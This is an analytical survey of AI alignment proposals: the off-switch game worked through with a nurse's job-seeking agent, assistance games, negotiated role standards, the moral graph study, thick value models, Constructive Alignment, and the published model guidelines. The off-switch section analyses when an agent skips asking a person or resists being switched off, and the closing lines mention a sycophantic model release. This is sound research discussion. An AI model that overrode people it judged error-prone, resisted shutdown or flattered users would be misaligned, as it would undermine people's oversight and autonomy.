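Suppose the nurse's agent is about to accept a job in her name. It believes that the job is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −15 otherwise, while no job is worth 0. Its expected results are:

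- 2.5 if it accepts the job without asking (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15).
- 7 if it asks and she always judges rightly, because she stops it whenever the job is bad (0.7 × 10).
- 4.7 if it asks and she errs 20% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 15).
- 1.25 if it asks and she guesses (half of 2.5).

The agent should therefore ask her unless she is wrong more than about 39% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. It gains because the person's decision is evidence about their goal. A power cut would not be, since it would stop good plans as often as bad ones.

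The agent has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. If two years of data raise its estimate of the chance of a good job to 95%, accepting without asking is worth 8.75. Asking someone who is wrong 20% of the time is worth only 7.45, so the agent signs the contract. It would now ask only someone who is wrong less than about 7% of the time. An agent that was completely certain would override anyone who might make a mistake.

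Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that an agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not show the child an off switch. But an agent could also misjudge an adult. If it assumes that a nurse is wrong 45% of the time when she is really wrong 10% of the time, it will act without asking her, for an expected value of 2.5, although asking would have been worth 5.85. Her right to say no would depend on the system's estimate of her judgment, which is seriously objectionable as paternalism. Designers could require the agent to ask before signing any contract, but they would have to add that rule because it does not follow from the game.

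Another version of the model assumes that a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of its error formula, the nurse would reject a good job 12% of the time but accept a bad one only 5% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 5.95. The formula may underestimate her mistakes about a change of career. That decision is important but also unfamiliar, so she could make the most mistakes there even though the formula predicts the fewest.

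The off-switch game still assumes that the person has a preference before anyone asks about it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with an opening move in which "Nature" picks the action's value, which the person knows and the machine doesn't. But if the nurse forms her preference while the agent is describing the job, she has no existing value to report, and her answer will partly reflect the description.

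Most early work on assistance games allowed only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistant in Minecraft that helps build a house from a plan only the human player can see. There are roughly 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, but houses have a regular structure, so the assistant can infer a good deal from the player's actions. The researchers tested assistants with a simulated player, on plans that were not used in training. Inferring the goal is much harder here than in the earlier work, but the plan is fixed before building starts, whereas a real builder might change it after seeing part of the house.

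### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger wants to go faster. People's preferences still matter on this view, but as evidence about what they value.

They argue that companies already do something like this when they train chatbots. Raters who compare two answers are usually asked which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater can judge that an answer follows the instructions well even if they have no use for it. So the training teaches a model an approximate standard for good answers, although engineers often describe it as learning what people prefer.

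Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal general assistant. It doesn't presume to be certain about what someone wants, and is careful about applying preferences from one part of life to another. It helps people understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. For example, it would give someone torn between accounting and skydiving information about both careers without ranking them. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects people other than the user, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt a colleague in anger, and refuse to help.

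Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also use negotiated standards instead of adding up everyone's preferences. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow it, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. The researchers think people will find it much easier to agree on requirements like this than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

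People may not agree even on requirements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each party can run its own system where that system hardly affects anyone else. In other cases, they suggest, designers could ask what people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. This gives a lot of power to whoever imagines the negotiation. For example, the company behind the nurse's agent might conclude that nurses would have agreed to receive its advertisements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair standards will require new political and economic institutions in which people can take part.

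A defender of preference satisfaction can object that such standards threaten people's autonomy. Suppose the nurse wants to work four night shifts a week to pay off a debt. An agent that only satisfies her preferences will book the shifts, but one with a standard of good assistance has grounds to argue with her and perhaps to delay. She knows her debts and her health better than the people who wrote the standard, and she has to live with the result. Doctors have often used their own ideas of good care to overrule patients, and an agent that manages someone's calendar and bank account could overrule that person more easily than a doctor could.

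This is a strong argument for following people's explicit instructions, but a weaker one for satisfying preferences that a system has inferred. If the agent books four night shifts because a model predicts she will be satisfied with them, it hasn't left the decision to her either. The system may also have caused the preference it is satisfying. The agent better protects her autonomy if it does what she asks, tells her anything important she may have missed, and lets her refuse its suggestions. A standard for assistants can require all of this, but whether it does depends on who writes it.

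### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way for a large group to write such standards together. They start from Charles Taylor's idea that people judge their wants as well as having them. They define a value as something people pay attention to when choosing that matters to them beyond its practical use. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that it is open is only practical, but considering whether they can talk intimately there reflects a value. People don't finish caring about intimacy, so a system built on such values doesn't need goals that it can complete.

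The researchers recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and took them through the following procedure:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
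2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the answer should take into account. If they offered a slogan, it could ask about choices they had made themselves or about people they admired. It then summarised what they paid attention to on a "values card", which they could edit.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
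4. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.
5. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that has itself scored well.

The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. On questions about legitimacy, the process scored higher than one in which people vote on each other's written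 statements.

On the abortion question, women who had had or considered an abortion most often described a value that the researchers call "Informed Autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The method therefore seems to have identified relevant experience without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts were. However, this is only one value in one scenario, and PageRank has the same weakness as the Borda count: adding or removing other values can change which of two values ranks higher.

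The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to GPT-4's storytelling. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write equally persuasive stories in which people move in the opposite direction, since the arrows would mean very little if participants approved of those too.

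Many participants also said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview may have helped them discover values they already had or form new ones.

The process may also hide disagreements instead of resolving them. Someone who begins with "abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl to find people with more life experience. He could sincerely endorse the card and still think the chatbot should advise her against an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that conflicts over slogans are often illusory because the values behind them are compatible. They accept that some conflicts are about power, with no wiser value that both sides could adopt. For those, they suggest voting or giving people separate models.

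They had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published these results, and they tested the process only in the United States. The study is decent evidence that Americans find the process fair, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on the graph would give better advice, or that people in Nigeria or China would agree with each other as readily.

### Structured models of value

The same three researchers later joined Zhi-Xuan and a larger group to apply this approach to institutions as well as chatbots. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person's values get lost as information passes through a chain of organisations. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company records it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. All three may improve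 their own numbers while the user becomes lonelier.

Their remedy is what they call thick models of value. Philosophers call a concept such as "cruel" thick because it both describes an act and judges it. A thick model likewise records more than the fact that someone prefers one option to another. It has a structure that sets out what kind of thing can count as a value and how values relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without deciding what they say. They describe four ways to supply the structure:

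- Limit what a value can be about. "Acquiring wealth" would not qualify if it is only a means to something else.
- Tie values and norms to what people do. A rule counts as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it.
- Look at what values and norms do for people. Honesty qualifies because it turns out to be useful to many different people in many situations.
- Require a new value to improve on an old one. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the person one is talking to may be a better guide than either, because it helps to explain when each should come first.

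If a user said she wanted to live more healthily, an assistant built this way would try to find out what she values about being healthy, rather than immediately optimising her blood test results. She might value the pleasure of moving around easily.

Edelman and colleagues also suggest changing how companies get paid. An AI intermediary could negotiate on behalf of thousands of gym members and pay the gym according to how much vitality they gain, instead of a monthly fee. The gym would then profit from members who exercise, whereas now it can profit from members who stay at home. But someone would have to measure vitality, and the gym would have an incentive to raise the measured score without improving members' health. Edelman and colleagues list preventing such manipulation as an unsolved problem.

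The approach also risks paternalism, because somebody has to decide what to filter out. Edelman and colleagues want to separate lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions. A man who grew up poor might regard building wealth as part of living well, and he could reasonably resent a system that treated it as only a means to an end. Edelman and colleagues reply that methods based on preferences need similar judgments. Economists who disregard choices made under addiction, for instance, have to decide what counts as addiction. This is a fair reply, and writing the judgments down at least lets people contest them. But a mistake in a shared model would spread to every organisation that used it.

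Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran criticise the same paper more sharply, saying that it specifies what coherence between people's values and institutions should look like but provides no mechanism for training or controlling a system to produce it.

### Governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, does not assume that preferences are stable. Any system that people use for long enough will affect what they want, so Kanwal and Tran ask how designers should limit and direct that influence. They divide preferences into four layers. The nurse might want an evening off (a short-term want), a higher income (a practical goal), to be a dependable nurse (part of her identity) and security for her family (a value). A job offer can fit her preferences in one layer and conflict with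 those in another.

Their mathematical sketch extends the changing-reward model of Carroll and colleagues. It tracks the outside world, the person's layered preferences and the person's beliefs, all of which may change at each step. It also separates what the system does from how its designers let it present options. For example, recommending a clinic is an action by the nurse's agent, while showing one large "accept" button and hiding the alternatives is part of the design. People can hold the company responsible for the design separately.

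The system then tries to increase the person's wellbeing, but only in ways that respect five constraints:

1. Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person should not look back and strongly prefer a different course that was readily available.
3. Bounded influence: it should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
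4. Epistemic integrity: it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

These constraints work better together than separately. The case of Bob, the grateful conspiracy theorist, would satisfy reflective endorsement, but the rule about factual beliefs would still prohibit a system from converting him. Together, the constraints improve on objectives based only on the judgment of the person's final self.

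The constraint on influence leaves much undecided. Suppose we could measure the nurse's interest in public health on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it would stay at 0.2 without the agent. A placement in a vaccination programme raises it permanently to 0.3. Kanwal and Tran's formula adds up the gap between her interest with and without the agent at every step, so if each step is a month, the placement uses 1.2 of her "influence budget" in a year. If her interest had instead risen to 0.7 for two months and then returned to 0.2, it would have used only 1.0. The formula counts a small lasting change as more influence than a large brief one. A second limit, on the gap at any one moment, could rule out the large change, but designers would have to decide where to set it.

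Designers would also have to decide what to compare her with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a pupil might be a human tutor, since education is supposed to change people. For an addict, what would happen without any intervention is a poor baseline, because limiting the system's influence would protect the addiction. They present their constraints as one possible set and acknowledge that every choice of baseline and limit involves value judgments.

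The main objection to the proposal is that it lacks measurable targets. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to represent the layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, or how large any of the limits should be. They report no experiment and describe the framework as a starting point. Until someone fills in these details, a company could claim to comply with the framework and nobody could check. As a first test, researchers could give some people an agent with a limit on its influence and others an agent without one, then compare how the two groups' values change over several months.

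The proposal also keeps a fixed target at a higher level. The system is supposed to estimate the person's true wellbeing over the whole period, including how well their life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. If the nurse would judge the year differently in January and December, somebody still has to decide how much each judgment counts. The constraints limit the damage if that decision is bad, but they don't help anyone make it well.

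Kanwal and Tran would make the requirements stricter as a system gains influence, so a tool with small and temporary effects, such as a route planner, could keep using a simple model of what people want.

### Written guidance for deployed models

Companies with millions of users guide their models partly through instructions in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document that explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Both companies expect a model to look beyond the literal request, within limits.

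Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks it to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it need not fix them unless asked. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing and avoid encouraging dependence that they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources of it. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

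OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions above users'. Within those limits, OpenAI wants the model to follow the intention behind a request. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI has also added guidance against encouraging users to isolate themselves or rely emotionally on the model.

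Under either document, a model could question the nurse's plan to work four night shifts a week, but should then usually help her arrange them. This answers much of the objection about autonomy, at least in principle. The model could still be paternalistic in smaller decisions, such as how often it raises a concern and how it words it. A user who hears the same warning every evening may give up her plan, even if the model never refuses to help.

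Edelman and colleagues doubt that text can guide a model reliably. Their examples include the Model Spec and constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training a model on a short list of principles. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right, and a new rule that fixes this case may cause trouble in others.

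This criticism is strongest against short lists of principles. The two companies' current documents include reasons and examples, which narrow the possible readings. Anthropic published its new constitution after Edelman and colleagues made their argument. Longer guidance can still leave a model to choose between conflicting considerations. Researchers could test how consistently it chooses by giving it many versions of the exam request and comparing the answers.

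The companies also write the guidance themselves. They can consult outsiders, but users don't vote on it, and a company can rewrite it at any time. A user who disagrees can switch to a competitor, but this is harder once an agent has years of her correspondence and manages many of her affairs. Processes like the moral graph are meant to address this problem, although a company would still decide whether to adopt the result.

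A model may also fail to follow written guidance. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec contained an instruction not to be sycophantic, but two months later OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.
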